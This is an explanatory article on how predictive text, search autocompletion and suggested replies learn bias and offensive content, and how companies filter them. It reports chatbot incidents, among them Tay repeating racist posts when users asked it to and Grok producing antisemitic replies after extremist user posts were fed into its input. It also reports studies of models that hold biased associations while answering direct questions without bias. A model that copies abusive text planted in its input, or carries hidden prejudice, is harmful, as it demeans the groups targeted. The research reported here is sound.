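# Bias and offensive content in predictive text and search suggestions, and how it is filtered

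## What suggestion features are and where their words come from

A suggestion feature offers words, queries or replies that the user can accept instead of typing them. Search engines, email services, messaging apps, chatbots and phone keyboards all include one. These features save keystrokes and help with spelling, and they draw their words largely from what other people have typed before. Some of what people type is insults, stereotypes and rumours, so a search box or keyboard can suggest an offensive phrase to someone who was about to write something harmless. Companies filter suggestions to prevent this, but the filters miss some offensive phrases and block some harmless ones.

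Four kinds of suggestion feature are common. Search autocompletion lists whole queries under the search box, so someone who types "how to boil an" can pick "how to boil an egg". Suggested replies are drafted answers to a message, which the user can edit or send. Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, a company post of January 2026, gives the example of Gmail drafting a reply to an aunt who asks whether she should bring cake instead of pie to a family gathering. Sentence completion finishes a sentence the user has begun. In Gmail's version, Smart Compose, a user who types "Look f" sees "orward to seeing you" and can press Tab to accept it. Keyboard prediction mostly works a word at a time. After "see you", a phone might offer "tomorrow", "soon" and "later".

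These features overlap. Chatbots such as Microsoft Copilot now complete the user's question inside the text box. *Chat-Ghosting* (Mishra, Mandal and colleagues, 2025) treats this as search autocompletion with a single suggestion instead of the usual ten or so.

### Ranking old queries and generating new text

Most of these features use a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to possible next words. The probability of a word given the words so far is written P(next word | words so far). The simplest way to estimate it is by counting. If "see you" occurs 1,000 times in a body of text and "tomorrow" follows it 300 times, then P(tomorrow | see you) = 0.3. The probability of a longer phrase is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it, so the probability of "tomorrow morning" after "see you" is P(tomorrow | see you) × P(morning | see you tomorrow).

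Models that count short runs of words in this way are called n-gram models. Microsoft's SwiftKey keyboard used them at first. Abouelenin, Abdelrehim and colleagues (2025) explain in *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* that Microsoft replaced them because, although they do well with short contexts, they handle long ones badly and generalise poorly to word sequences absent from the training data. Microsoft turned to small neural networks, and then to a transformer, the design behind today's large chatbots, at a size of about 6 megabytes so that it runs on a phone. All of these models estimate the probability of the next word. A high probability means that the training text often continues that way, whether or not the result is true or decent.

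Search autocompletion can work without next-word probabilities. In the classic method, called most popular completion, the system stores past queries in a tree of letters, follows the branches that spell the prefix (the text typed so far), and returns the most frequent queries it finds there. Every suggestion is therefore something a person once typed. A generative system builds its text piece by piece, so it can also suggest text that nobody has typed before.

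The difference matters most for unusual prefixes. Mishra and colleagues compared the methods on four collections of conversations. Lookup and n-grams beat the neural models in both quality and speed on text that had already occurred in the data, but the neural models did better on new text, which made up 94% of one test set.

In *Unifying Ranking and Generation in Query Auto-Completion*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), most of them at Apple, measured how generating suggestions affects safety in a mobile app search. A query log may hold nothing useful for a prefix such as "apps take me to the moo", one of their examples. Their system retrieves related queries and catalogue entries and passes them to a large language model, which writes the whole list at once, in this case with space-exploration apps. On 50,000 prefixes from real traffic, the older system, which ranks logged queries, returned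 suggestions for 84.6% of requests, and a safety classifier (a model that scores text for harmful content) flagged at least one suggestion for 0.37%. The system using the large model covered 93.0%, and the flagged share rose to 0.65%.

A small part of that rise is mechanical, since a system that shows nothing more often has fewer chances to offend. Per request answered, the rates are about 0.44% and 0.70%. A bigger concern is that the classifier used for scoring had also steered the generator's training, so 0.65% may be too low. Without that last stage of training, the figure was 1.01%. But in a live test on a tenth of the traffic, users typed 5.44% fewer characters, and that convenience gives a company a fairly strong reason to accept the trade-off.

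### From keystroke to screen

*Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019) described Google's system in enough detail to trace how it handles a single typed letter, though Google may well have changed parts of the design since. Suppose a user is answering an email that reads "Thursday is great!" and has typed "I will work on T".

The new letter goes to a server as a request. The server combines the prefix with some context: the subject line, the previous email, the date and time, and the user's locale. It then searches for candidates using a method called beam search. Because the prefix stops in the middle of a word, only words that begin with T qualify at first. The program keeps a short list of the most probable beginnings, extends each one with its most probable next words, discards all but the best, and repeats until a candidate reaches a punctuation mark, an end marker or a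 maximum length. The system can filter during this process by dropping offensive or otherwise unwanted words before they enter any candidate.

Each finished candidate has a confidence score, which is the logarithm of its probability adjusted for length. Without the adjustment, long phrases would nearly always score below short ones, because each added word multiplies the total probability by a number below one. In an invented example, a completion whose four words have probabilities of 0.9, 0.95, 0.6 and 0.9 has a total probability of about 0.46, but its average logarithm per word is fairly high, at −0.19. Gmail displays the top candidate only if its score clears a threshold, which Google sets according to how often it wants suggestions to appear. Here the user sees "hursday". If the earlier email had proposed Tuesday, the same keystroke would have produced "uesday". The whole round trip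 has to take less than 60 milliseconds for nine requests in ten.

The threshold holds back completions to which the model assigns a low probability. It doesn't work as a safety check, because a stereotype about a group of people may have a very high probability.

In a search engine, the filter usually works on complete queries. *On the Social and Technical Challenges of Web Search Autosuggestion Moderation* (Hazen, Olteanu and colleagues, 2020) describes how the system mines candidates from past searches, ranks them for the prefix, suppresses those flagged by its lists, rules or classifiers, and displays the rest. To save time, Yuan and colleagues use their large model to prepare and store suggestions for common prefixes in advance, so serving one takes under a millisecond. Rare prefixes go to a smaller model that has to generate suggestions in roughly a tenth of a second. The smaller model's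 flagged share was 0.72%, slightly higher than the large model's.

### Whose words they are

Search suggestions come mainly from the query log, the search engine's record of the searches people have made. Google states on its help page, as of July 2026, that predictions reflect real searches, and that its systems also consider the language of the query, the user's location, trending interest and the user's own past searches. According to Google, autocomplete may also predict single words and phrases from "word patterns found across the web". Google advises against comparing predictions with Google Trends, its public tool for measuring search interest, because the list does not simply show the most common queries. An offensive prediction is therefore weak evidence of how many people searched for it.

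Email completion models are trained on email. After cleaning their data, Chen and colleagues had about 8 billion English messages by Gmail users and used four fifths of them for training. The cleaning replaced rare words and personal names with placeholders and removed greetings and sign-offs. Nobody on the project could look at the messages, which protected the people who wrote them but also meant the developers could look for bias only in the model's output.

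Gmail then mixes in the user's own habits. A small n-gram model of the user's sent mail from the past few months contributes to every prediction:

P(final) = α × P(personal) + (1 − α) × P(global)

In Google's offline tests, suggestions best matched what people actually wrote when α was 0.4. Because suggestions are personalised, two people who type the same prefix can see different words. Google promises on its current help page, *Use Smart Compose in Gmail*, that nobody else, including an employer's administrators, can see a user's personalised suggestions. This is sensible, but it also prevents outside auditors from examining them.

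Keyboard suggestions come from models trained first on public web text and then on users' private typing. Abouelenin and colleagues trained SwiftKey's model on up to 479 million sentences from Twitter and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and then on up to 628 million sentences typed by 6.8 million users. They used filters with fixed dictionaries to remove profane words from the data. In the second stage, they added random noise during training, a technique called differential privacy, so that no single person's typing had much influence on the model. The model still learns phrases that thousands of people type, including common stereotypes.

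Google's keyboard, Gboard, also trains its small prediction model on phone chats invented by a large language model, as *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) describes. Pre-training on these chats improved next-word accuracy by 22.8%, in relative terms, over pre-training on ordinary web text. Google still considers it critical to finish training on real typing, which it does on users' own devices.

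### The move to larger models

Gmail's original suggested replies, called Smart Reply, came from a small list that people had vetted. In January 2026 Google updated them to Suggested Replies, which Gemini, its family of large language models, writes afresh for each conversation. Gemini draws on a user's past emails for style, greetings and sign-offs, and also for "what's going on in your life", as Fortune (2026) quoted Barnes, the head of Gmail. By August, Google's help page listed the personalised version as available only in English and only with certain Workspace or AI plans. Google also warns there that Gemini may suggest "inaccurate or inappropriate information".

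Smart Compose learned from users' emails. Google has denied training Gemini on them, according to HotHardware's *Billions Of Gmail Users Have A Decision To Make* (2026). If that is true, Gemini draws facts and tone from the mailbox as it writes, but any general assumptions it has about aunts, nurses or investors come from other text.

Suggestion features are still spreading. On 10 November 2026, Google (2026) began to extend Help me write, which drafts a whole email from a short instruction, to all adult users of its Workspace accounts for schools and businesses, with the feature on by default. *Google Messages is working on personalized Smart Replies* (Schenck and AssembleDebug, 2026) describes an option, found in unreleased code, for text message replies that match the tone of a chat, though Google may never release it. In search, Google's *A new era for AI Search* announced in May a new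 search box with AI suggestions that "go beyond autocomplete".

The older systems are still in use. Smart Compose runs in five languages, and Gboard uses small models for next-word prediction and large ones for proofreading. In 2026 one person may well see text from different sources within the same hour: a search suggestion taken from logged queries, a word predicted by a small model and a draft written by Gemini.

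### What makes a suggestion problematic

Hazen and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft and had access to Bing's search logs, found no standard definition of a problematic suggestion and adopted a broad one. It covers suggestions that may be unexpectedly offensive, discriminatory or biased, or that may promote deceit, misinformation or something else harmful, such as violent or suicidal content. The word "unexpectedly" makes the definition depend on what the user has typed. Completing "can you purchase" with "a gun online" is troubling because the user has given no sign of wanting a weapon, but the same query would be much less surprising if they had already typed "a gun". The word "may" widens the definition to include suggestions that have not yet hurt anyone, and it leaves open whose reaction counts.

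Problematic suggestions can be described along four dimensions: content, target, structure and harm. In "girls are [bad at math]", where brackets mark the suggested text, the content is a stereotype, meaning a general belief about a social group that people apply to its members. The target is girls, the structure is a short assertion, and the harm is that readers may come to believe the stereotype or feel confirmed in believing it. "nasa is [a joke]" has the same structure, but the target is an organisation and the likely harm is to its reputation. "what to do when [someone dies]" is a question that insults nobody but can still hurt a grieving reader. A filter that checks only for offensive content would miss this last case, which is a good reason to consider harm separately from content.

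Offensive words, biased associations and unequal treatment of groups are different problems, though they are easily confused. Whether a word is offensive depends on its context. Hazen and colleagues contrast "scum" after a person's name with "what is pond [scum]". A suggestion can also express a biased association without using an offensive word. For example, "girls should play [softball]" can reinforce the idea that baseball is for boys.

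A suggestion can be part of a pattern of unequal treatment even if it is unobjectionable on its own. When Chen and colleagues tested Smart Compose, the sentence "I am meeting an investor next week" led to the suggestion "Did you want to meet him", and the same sentence about a nurse led to "her". Many investors are men and many nurses are women, so a reviewer who saw either suggestion alone would probably let it pass. The bias appears only when the two are compared, so a filter that inspects one suggestion at a time will miss it.

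## How models learn bias and abuse from what users write

Gmail's "him" for an investor and "her" for a nurse came out of ordinary training, and a few invented emails are enough to show how. Suppose a collection contains 100 messages in which someone mentions an investor and then writes "Did you want to meet", followed by "him" or "her". In 80 of them the writer chose "him". Counting gives:

P(him | investor) = 80/100 = 0.8

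P(her | investor) = 20/100 = 0.2

Another 50 messages mention a nurse, and 45 of those continue with "her", so P(her | nurse) = 0.9. Each writer was referring to a particular person, and none wrote anything rude or made any claim about what women can do. The association between "nurse" and "her" appears only when the messages are counted together.

A neural network keeps no such counts, but training pushes it towards the same numbers. For each word in the training text, the program computes a penalty: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. It then adjusts the model to lower the average penalty. If the model gives "him" a probability of q after "investor", and "her" the rest, the average penalty over the 100 messages is:

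−0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q)

At q = 0.5, which treats the two pronouns alike, the penalty is 0.69. At q = 0.95 it is 0.64. The penalty is lowest, at 0.50, when q = 0.8, which is the share in the data. A model that treats the pronouns alike therefore predicts less well than one that matches the imbalance, and training will push it toward the imbalance unless someone gives it another goal.

Google's real case seems to have been similar. A company research scientist found the problem in January 2018, a few months before Smart Compose launched, by typing the sentence about the investor, according to *Google blocks gendered pronouns like 'her' or 'him'*, a Reuters story published by Global News. Reuters explained that men have long dominated finance and science, so a system that learns from billions of sentences will predict "he" for an investor or engineer. Chen and colleagues gave examples of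 the problem but did not report how skewed the probabilities were. The Smart Compose team tried several workarounds but found none that was unbiased or worthwhile, so it barred gendered pronouns from suggestions. At the time, Google's and Apple's keyboards also offered "policeman" to complete "police" and "salesman" to complete "sales".

### Associations in word vectors

Simple counting doesn't work well for rare words, because the training text may never contain a phrase like "venture capitalist" before a pronoun. Neural models instead represent each word as a list of numbers, called a word vector, and training gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar surroundings. "Venture capitalist" ends up near "investor", so the model can treat the two alike. This helps with rare words, but it can also spread a stereotype to words for which the data contain hardly any direct evidence.

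In 2016 two groups measured how much of this had happened in widely used vectors. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, adapted a psychological test called the Implicit Association Test. In the original, people sort words into paired categories as fast as they can, and they are quicker when the pairing seems natural to them, such as flowers with pleasant words. The adapted version replaces reaction time with the similarity of two vectors, measured as the cosine of the angle between them. For a word w and two sets of attribute words, A and B, the association is:

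s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

If A holds pleasant words and B unpleasant ones, a positive s means w is closer to the pleasant ones. To compare two groups of words, such as flowers and insects, the test divides the difference between their average s values by the standard deviation of s across all the words in both groups. This effect size cannot exceed 2, and psychologists usually call 0.8 large. The vectors came from 840 billion words of web text.

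| Words compared | Association found | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | Flowers with pleasant words | 1.50 |
| European American and African American first names | European American names with pleasant words | 1.41 |
| Male and female first names | Male names with career, female names with family | 1.81 |
| Maths and arts words | Maths with male terms, arts with female terms | 1.06 |
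| Science and arts words | Science with male terms, arts with female terms | 1.24 |

Among 38,797 people who took the human version of the career and family test, the effect size was 0.72. The effect size for web text was more than twice as large, but it measures variation between words, while the human figure measures variation between people, so the two can't be used to compare how sexist the web and the volunteers are.

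The same vectors also contained accurate information. The gender associations of 50 occupation words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in those jobs, according to US government statistics for 2015. The same procedure also learned to place African American names nearer to unpleasant words, and nothing in its arithmetic distinguishes that prejudice from the facts about employment. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues argue that people can identify a prejudice only by the harm it does, so no purely algorithmic method can remove it. That seems right, at least for methods that use only the text. A program that deleted every association with gender, for example, would also delete the facts about employment.

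Models can learn bias from edited news as well as from the open web, so a company that kept every abusive user out of its data would still have this problem. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, tested word vectors trained on Google News articles, many of them by professional journalists. Their program searched for word pairs that fit the pattern "she is to x as he is to y", and ten US crowd workers judged each of 150 results. At least half the workers judged 72 of the pairs appropriate, such as queen and king, and 29 stereotyped, such as nurse and surgeon, or sewing and carpentry.

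Some of the bias was indirect. "Receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" to gender. Deleting "he" and "she" from a model's vocabulary would not remove that link.

They also warn that raw counts can mislead. "Male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse", because writers tend to mention a person's sex when they find it surprising. Counting only those phrases would suggest that nursing is a man's job. The vectors are based on all the surrounding words, and they place "nurse" nearer to "female".

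### Abuse and stereotypes in generated text

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) measured how often language models produce toxic (rude, hateful or abusive) text. The study took about 100,000 sentences from web pages and cut each one in half. Five language models each continued every first half 25 times, much as autocomplete continues a prefix. Perspective API, a widely used classifier, scored every text, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as toxic.

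When the first half of a sentence was harmless, the five models still wrote at least one toxic continuation for 44% to 60% of the sentences. GPT-3, by far the largest, did so for 50%. When the first half was toxic, the range was 82% to 90%.

GPT-2's 48% is the share of harmless openings that it continued with toxic text at least once in 25 tries. If every harmless opening carried the same risk, only about 2.6% of its single continuations would be toxic. The risk varies between openings, so the true average must be somewhat higher. The researchers drew equal numbers of sentences from four bands of toxicity, so about half of the full sentences were toxic. By their published counts, at least a third of the "harmless" openings are the first halves of toxic sentences. People writing to a colleague probably begin such sentences less often. The models also picked their words partly at random, whereas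 a keyboard offers the most probable ones.

The rate in a real product should therefore be lower, perhaps much lower, but it may still be too high. *GLaM* (2021), which describes a large language model tested on the same sentences, suggests that even one toxic suggestion in 100 would be very problematic for an application.

Gehman and colleagues also tested how training text affects the output. Training GPT-2 further on non-toxic web text lowered the 48% to 23%, while training it further on toxic text raised the figure to 77%. The model and the test sentences were the same, so the training text must account for most of the difference. GPT-2's original data was not especially toxic. OpenAI gathered its web pages from links on the discussion site Reddit and excluded links from a list of offensive communities there, but about 4.3% of the documents still scored as toxic.

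A more direct link to search boxes comes from Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij (2021), in *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious*. They typed questions such as "Why are comedians so" into Google, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo and collected about 2,000 stereotypes of 274 social groups from the completions. Then they gave language models the same questions with the last word blanked out, took the 200 most probable words for the blank, and ranked them by how specific each was to the group. For "strict" and parents, the score is:

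log [P(strict | Why are parents so …) / P(strict | Why are … so …)]

The denominator is the probability the model gives "strict" when the group is also blanked out. Dividing by it removes words that would fit anyone. In an invented example, if "strict" has a probability of 0.04 for parents and 0.01 with no group named, the ratio is 4, so the model links strictness to parents in particular.

The models recovered search-engine stereotypes to broadly similar extents, and most did best with stereotypes about countries. One of them, BERT, was trained on books and Wikipedia, not search queries, so the stereotypes people type into search boxes evidently appear in those sources too.

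A question like "Why are comedians so" presupposes a generalisation, so almost any adjective that completes it will be a stereotype. The results therefore show which stereotype a model produces when the question forces one, but very little about how often it would produce one unprompted. None of the three search engines returned a stereotype about gay people, presumably because the companies suppress those completions. Suppression does not change the text from which models learn, and RoBERTa, a relative of BERT trained on more web text, completed the same kinds of question about homosexuals with "dirty" and "filthy".

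### Chatbots trained on conversations

Chat data are also difficult to learn from because people write things to friends that they would never publish, and because they like to provoke machines. The famous example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day, after it had posted racist messages and praise for Hitler. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by some users. Those users had found that Tay would repeat a sentence on request, so some of the worst posts were copies and involved no learning. Other offensive posts came without such a request, and Microsoft did not explain in its apology what had caused them.

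The South Korean chatbot Lee Luda is more informative because a regulator investigated how it worked. Scatter Lab, a Seoul company, launched it on Facebook Messenger in December 2020 with the persona of a 20-year-old student, and it soon had more than 750,000 users. It told one of them that it "despised" gays and lesbians, as Agence France-Presse reported in the South China Morning Post, and Scatter Lab suspended it 19 days after launch. DW's *'Deepfakes' rattle South Korea's tech culture* described the chatbot as "effectively hijacked by users", which would make its case similar to Tay's.

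The regulator's findings, summarised in the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, suggest that this explanation is incomplete. Scatter Lab had trained the system on about 9.4 billion messages from KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app, which 600,000 people had provided while using two of the company's other apps. To answer a user, the chatbot, Lee Luda, selected a message from a store of 100 million that women in their twenties had sent. A hostile user could steer the conversation towards an offensive reply, but only if that message was already in the store. Some of those messages may have been jokes, or replies to something quite different, and they lost that context when the chatbot sent them to a stranger.

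The design resembles older search autocompletion and Gmail's first Smart Reply, although Gmail's list was vetted and much smaller. Scatter Lab's legal trouble has mostly concerned privacy. The regulator fined it 103.3 million won (about $92,900) in 2021 for misusing personal data. According to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, a Seoul court ordered the company in June 2025 to pay damages of up to 400,000 won per person because it had failed to get meaningful consent. The judgment was then under appeal.

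### What Grok copied from live posts

A model can also produce abuse picked up from user posts it has just processed. On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler in public replies and at one point called itself "MechaHitler", as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported. xAI traced this to an update to the code that supplies the chatbot's input, and said that outdated code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", some of them extremist, for 16 hours. iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the fault was "independent of the underlying language model".

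That claim makes sense given how these systems work. Training determines how a language model calculates the probability of the next word from the preceding text, but the program around the model supplies that text, which may include the company's instructions, a thread of posts or a user's old emails. If the program inserts a page of extremist posts, the most probable continuation changes without any further training. Tests reported in *GLaM*, before Grok existed, had already found that the toxicity of the model's output closely followed the toxicity of the text it was continuing.

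xAI's account is also a convenient one for xAI, since it clears the company's main product. Other explanations circulated that week. The company's written instructions to Grok had played a part as well, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*, including one that began "You tell it like it is". Musk's own version, quoted by PolitiFact, was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". These are compatible with xAI's statement, because instructions, prompts and other people's posts all reach the model as words to continue. But no such text could have drawn fluent Nazi rhetoric from a model that had never learned any. The inserted posts can explain why it appeared on 8 July, and training has to explain why Grok could write it.

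An engineer can often tell whether a model copied abuse from the inserted posts by running the same request without them. If the abuse disappears, the model was copying, and if it remains, the cause is in the training or the instructions. xAI could delete the faulty code, but an association learned in training keeps affecting the output until someone retrains the model or filters what it writes.

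Suggested replies are open to the same kind of copying, because Gemini's input includes the message being answered. If that message is a hostile email, Gemini has to generate a polite reply from input that includes hostile text.

### What post-training changes

After learning from raw text, large models now go through post-training, which is further training that shapes how they respond. Typically, people or other models grade sample answers, and the program adjusts the model to make highly graded answers more probable. This adds the second goal that was missing in the investor example.

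Grading a model's suggestions during training does reduce open abuse. In the app-search system that Yuan and colleagues described, the last stage of training cut the share of requests with a flagged suggestion by about a third. But grading can correct only what the grader notices, and a suggestion that refers to an investor as "him" looks harmless on its own.

Dialect is a good test of what graders miss. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) borrowed a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in two dialects. They gave language models short texts in African American English or Standard American English and asked for predictions about the writers, without mentioning race. In one setting, the two texts had the same meaning, so the model could not be reacting to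 a difference in subject. An invented example of such a pair is "he be working late" and "he is usually working late". In the other setting, the meanings differed, as they do in real life.

The models associated writers of African American English with much more negative traits and less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials, they were also more likely to convict these writers and to sentence them to death. The same models gave far more favourable descriptions when prompted directly about African Americans. Training on human feedback had not removed the dialect prejudice, and in some cases it had widened the gap between a model's responses to direct questions about race and its assessments of writers whose race was not mentioned.

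These models, up to GPT-4, are now old, but *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations* (Bai et al., 2025) found a similar split in eight later or comparable models that had been through post-training. Using a method based on the Implicit Association Test, the researchers asked each model to match the words on a list to one of two names or groups and, in a separate test, to choose between two people for a role. The models showed stereotyped patterns across race, gender, religion and health, even though they do well when asked directly whether a stereotype is true.

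Such tests may not predict much about ordinary use, where a model that was forced to assign "salary" to one of two names could instead decline or mention both. Neither study tested a suggestion feature, but these features resemble the indirect tests more than the direct ones. Someone who types "I am meeting an investor" isn't asking for an opinion about women in finance, so a model's training to answer such questions politely may never affect its suggestions. An auditor could check this fairly easily by sending the same message in two dialects and comparing the replies that Gmail proposes.

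### Whose text the model reflects

A common defence of biased suggestions is that the system only mirrors its users, and some evidence supports this. The word vectors closely matched US employment figures. Gehman and colleagues found that 2.1% of documents in one collection of web text and 4.3% in the other were toxic, not far from the 0.1% to 3% that earlier research had found online.

The trouble is that a model learns from texts, and some people write far more of them than others. For any prefix, what it learns is a weighted average:

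P(word | prefix) = sum over groups of (the group's share of the text containing that prefix) × (how often the group continues it with that word)

Suppose, hypothetically, that 1% of users write 30% of all messages about some minority, and that they complete a certain prefix with a slur half the time. Everyone else does so 2% of the time. The model learns a probability of 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.02, or about 0.16. If each user counted equally, the probability would be 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.02, or about 0.025. The model's probability is accurate for the text but more than six times the average across users. SwiftKey's privacy method, which limits how far one person's typing can shift the model, probably reduces this effect. A company that trains on scraped web pages often cannot tell who wrote what, so it cannot easily do the same.

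The choice of training pages skews the sample further. GPT-2 learned from pages linked by Reddit users, who skew male. Gehman and colleagues found that at least 40,000 of its roughly 8 million training documents had also appeared on a pro-Trump forum that Reddit later restricted, and at least 4,000 on a white nationalist forum that it banned. Cleaning the data can also distort the sample, because toxicity classifiers tend to flag harmless African American English. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues note that their web text did not represent any one population, although it seemed disproportionately American. For a user in Lagos or Manila, suggestions from a model trained on such text largely reflect other people's assumptions.

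The articles a company chooses for training can change how a model describes people. Choenni and colleagues trained copies of several models a little further, each on 4,354 articles from a single news outlet. After training on New Yorker articles, RoBERTa described the police as "cold", "unreliable" and "deadly". After Fox News articles, its words included "polite", "loyal" and "exceptional". The researchers caution against ranking the outlets on this basis, because they picked out a few interesting examples. But about 1,000 articles were enough to produce visible shifts.

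They also compared the emotions that different models associated with social groups, and found little or no correlation between the smaller and larger versions of the same model, even though both had learned from the same data. This is even stronger evidence against the idea that a model simply reflects its text, because two versions that did so should have agreed.

Even a perfectly representative sample would not solve the investor problem. In the invented emails, 0.8 is the correct probability of "him", but the user is meeting one particular investor next week, and in a fifth of such messages that investor is a woman.

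## Why suggestion features amplify what they learn

A model that matches its data exactly can still produce exaggerated suggestions, because the software has to choose which words to show. Smart Compose displays only the likeliest completion, so if 80% of past writers chose "him" for an investor, every user would have seen "him" until Google barred pronouns.

### Choosing the likeliest words

Most suggestion features choose in this way. Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016), in *Smart Reply*, define the task of Google's first suggested replies as finding the response r with the highest probability, given the original message o:

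r* = argmax P(r | o)

"Argmax" means the r with the highest probability. In search, a method called most popular completion works similarly, ranking queries by past frequency. *Neural Methods for Effective, Efficient, and Exposure-Aware Information Retrieval* (2020) notes that this ranking approximates a maximum-likelihood choice.

The alternative is sampling, in which the program picks a word at random in proportion to its probability. A sampler would offer "him" to 80% of users and "her" to 20%, which preserves the balance in the data. But its suggestions would be right for only 68% of messages (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 80% if it always offered "him". A company that judges its system by how often users accept suggestions will therefore prefer the most likely word.

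Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, make the same point with photographs of women in health care. Suppose twice as many are labelled "nurse" as "doctor", and nothing in the pictures tells the two apart. The most accurate program labels every woman a nurse, whereas a sampler labels two thirds of them nurses. They also measured the effect in a real collection of labelled photographs. For activities in which 60% to 80% of the people shown were women, the average was about 70%, but a model trained on the collection predicted "female" 90% of the time. The figure was probably below 100% because many photographs show clearly whether the person is a man or a woman.

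Sampling can show users rare slurs. If a slur follows some prefix 2% of the time, a sampler will show it to one in 50 users who type that prefix, while a system that shows only the most likely word will never show it. But when the most likely word is a stereotype, that system shows it to everyone who types the prefix.

Showing several options can avoid both problems. A keyboard that offers "him" and "her" side by side favours neither, at least if users ignore the order. But the most likely options are often nearly the same. When Google's system ranked replies to the message "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?", nine of the top ten meant yes, and the tenth was "What time?". Google therefore grouped replies by meaning and allowed only one from each group. If the remaining top replies included a yes but no refusal, the system replaced the third reply with a refusal, such as "Sorry, I won't be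 able to make it tomorrow."

Google varied the replies to make them more useful, and users preferred the variety. When Kannan and colleagues switched this feature off, clicks fell by about 7.5% in relative terms. The same technique could counter a stereotype, but someone would first have to decide which differences matter. A program that groups replies by meaning may put "Did you want to meet him" and "Did you want to meet her" in the same group unless a person sets it to separate them.

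People also tend to use the suggestions listed first. Of the suggested replies that people used, 45% came from the first position, 35% from the second and 20% from the third. The drop is steeper in search. Mitra, Shokouhi and colleagues (2014), in *On User Interactions with Query Auto-Completion*, studied about 1.6 million Bing queries and found that people used the second suggestion less than 40% as often as the first. They could not tell how much of this drop came from the second suggestion being less relevant and how much from people trusting whatever is on top.

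### Accepted suggestions as training data

When a user accepts a suggestion, it becomes part of an email or a query log, and a later model may learn from it. This is a feedback loop, and a simple model shows how it could work. Let p be the share of the majority form in the data, and a the fraction of new text that consists of accepted suggestions. Then:

p(next) = (1 − a) × p + a

If p starts at 0.60 and a is 0.10, the majority form's share rises to 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.64 after one round of retraining and to 0.676 after two. The minority form loses a tenth of its share each round, so the majority form makes up about 86% of the text after ten rounds and about 95% after twenty.

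The value of a is plausible, since Smart Reply helped write 10% of mobile replies in Google's Inbox app in 2016. The formula also assumes, more doubtfully, that the system always suggests the majority form, that each new model learns only from the latest text, and that what people type unaided shifts along with the data. If the majority form's share of unaided typing stays at the original 60%, its overall share rises only to 64%.

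The formula also assumes that people who would have written the minority form accept the suggestion as readily as everyone else. That assumption probably fails for pronouns. Someone who is meeting a woman next week will reject "him", and most people who accept it would have typed it anyway, so their text doesn't change. A loop is more likely where users have no firm preference, such as between "many thanks" and "thanks so much", or between several queries that all look interesting.

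In search, users may also click on a suggestion because it shocks them. Hiemstra (2020) argues in *Reducing Misinformation in Query Autocompletions* that such clicks make an offensive query more frequent in the log, so the system keeps recommending it and may never learn that the suggestion was a mistake. Ranking could speed this up if suggestions higher on the list get more clicks. In an invented example, 1,000 people type out one of two queries, and 510 type the first. Another 100 people pick from the suggestion list, where the second query gets 40% as many clicks as the first. The first query now has about 581 of 1,100 searches, and its lead has grown from 2 percentage points to nearly 6.

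There is some evidence that suggestions add searches to the log. *Hidden Hate* (Stephens-Davidowitz, 2019), a study of antisemitism using Google search data, concludes that Google's suggestions had led people to make antisemitic searches they might not otherwise have made. After Google removed the suggestion "are Jews evil" in 2016, people asked such questions about 10% less often over the next 12 months than over the previous 12, according to figures from Stephens-Davidowitz that Hiemstra cites. If the removal caused the whole drop, the suggestion had been responsible for roughly a tenth of those searches. But a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, and press coverage of the removal may have prompted some people to search.

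Taori and Hashimoto tested complete feedback loops in the laboratory. In each round they added new examples, some labelled by people and some by the current model, and then retrained the model on everything so far. On the photographs, the share of "female" answers rose from 90% to 97% after 16 rounds when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and to 95% when it supplied half. For activities in which most people were men, the share of "male" answers rose. But when a model was trained on pictures that were half dogs, the share of "dog" answers grew by less than one percentage point over 90 rounds, even with 80% of new labels coming from the model, because it could usually recognise a dog.

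They also derived a limit on the damage. Let δ be the most by which a model's output can depart from the data it has just learned from, and suppose that δ does not grow as the data do. If people contribute m new examples in each round and the model contributes k, the total drift from the original human data never exceeds:

δ × (m + k) / m

The multiplier is 5 if the model supplies 80% of new examples, but only about 1.11 if it supplies 10%, as in the toy model. At 10%, feedback can add at most 11% to the worst exaggeration that selection causes in a single round. This assumes people's own writing doesn't change, but it suggests that selection is the bigger problem for most suggestion features today.

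A loop can even make output less offensive. In another experiment, Taori and Hashimoto had GPT-2 complete the half-sentences that Gehman and colleagues had collected, with the model again supplying 80% of the new text. A classifier judged 23% of the original completions toxic. With a form of sampling, the model's own rate was 14.5% and did not change after 13 rounds. With beam search, the method in Smart Compose, the rate fell from 14.5% to 11.5%. Toxic completions were the minority, so the search for likely text tended to leave them out. Beam search did amplify a harmless feature of the text, as the average number of quotation marks per text rose from 2.5 to 5.7, compared with a rise from 0.4 to 0.6 under sampling.

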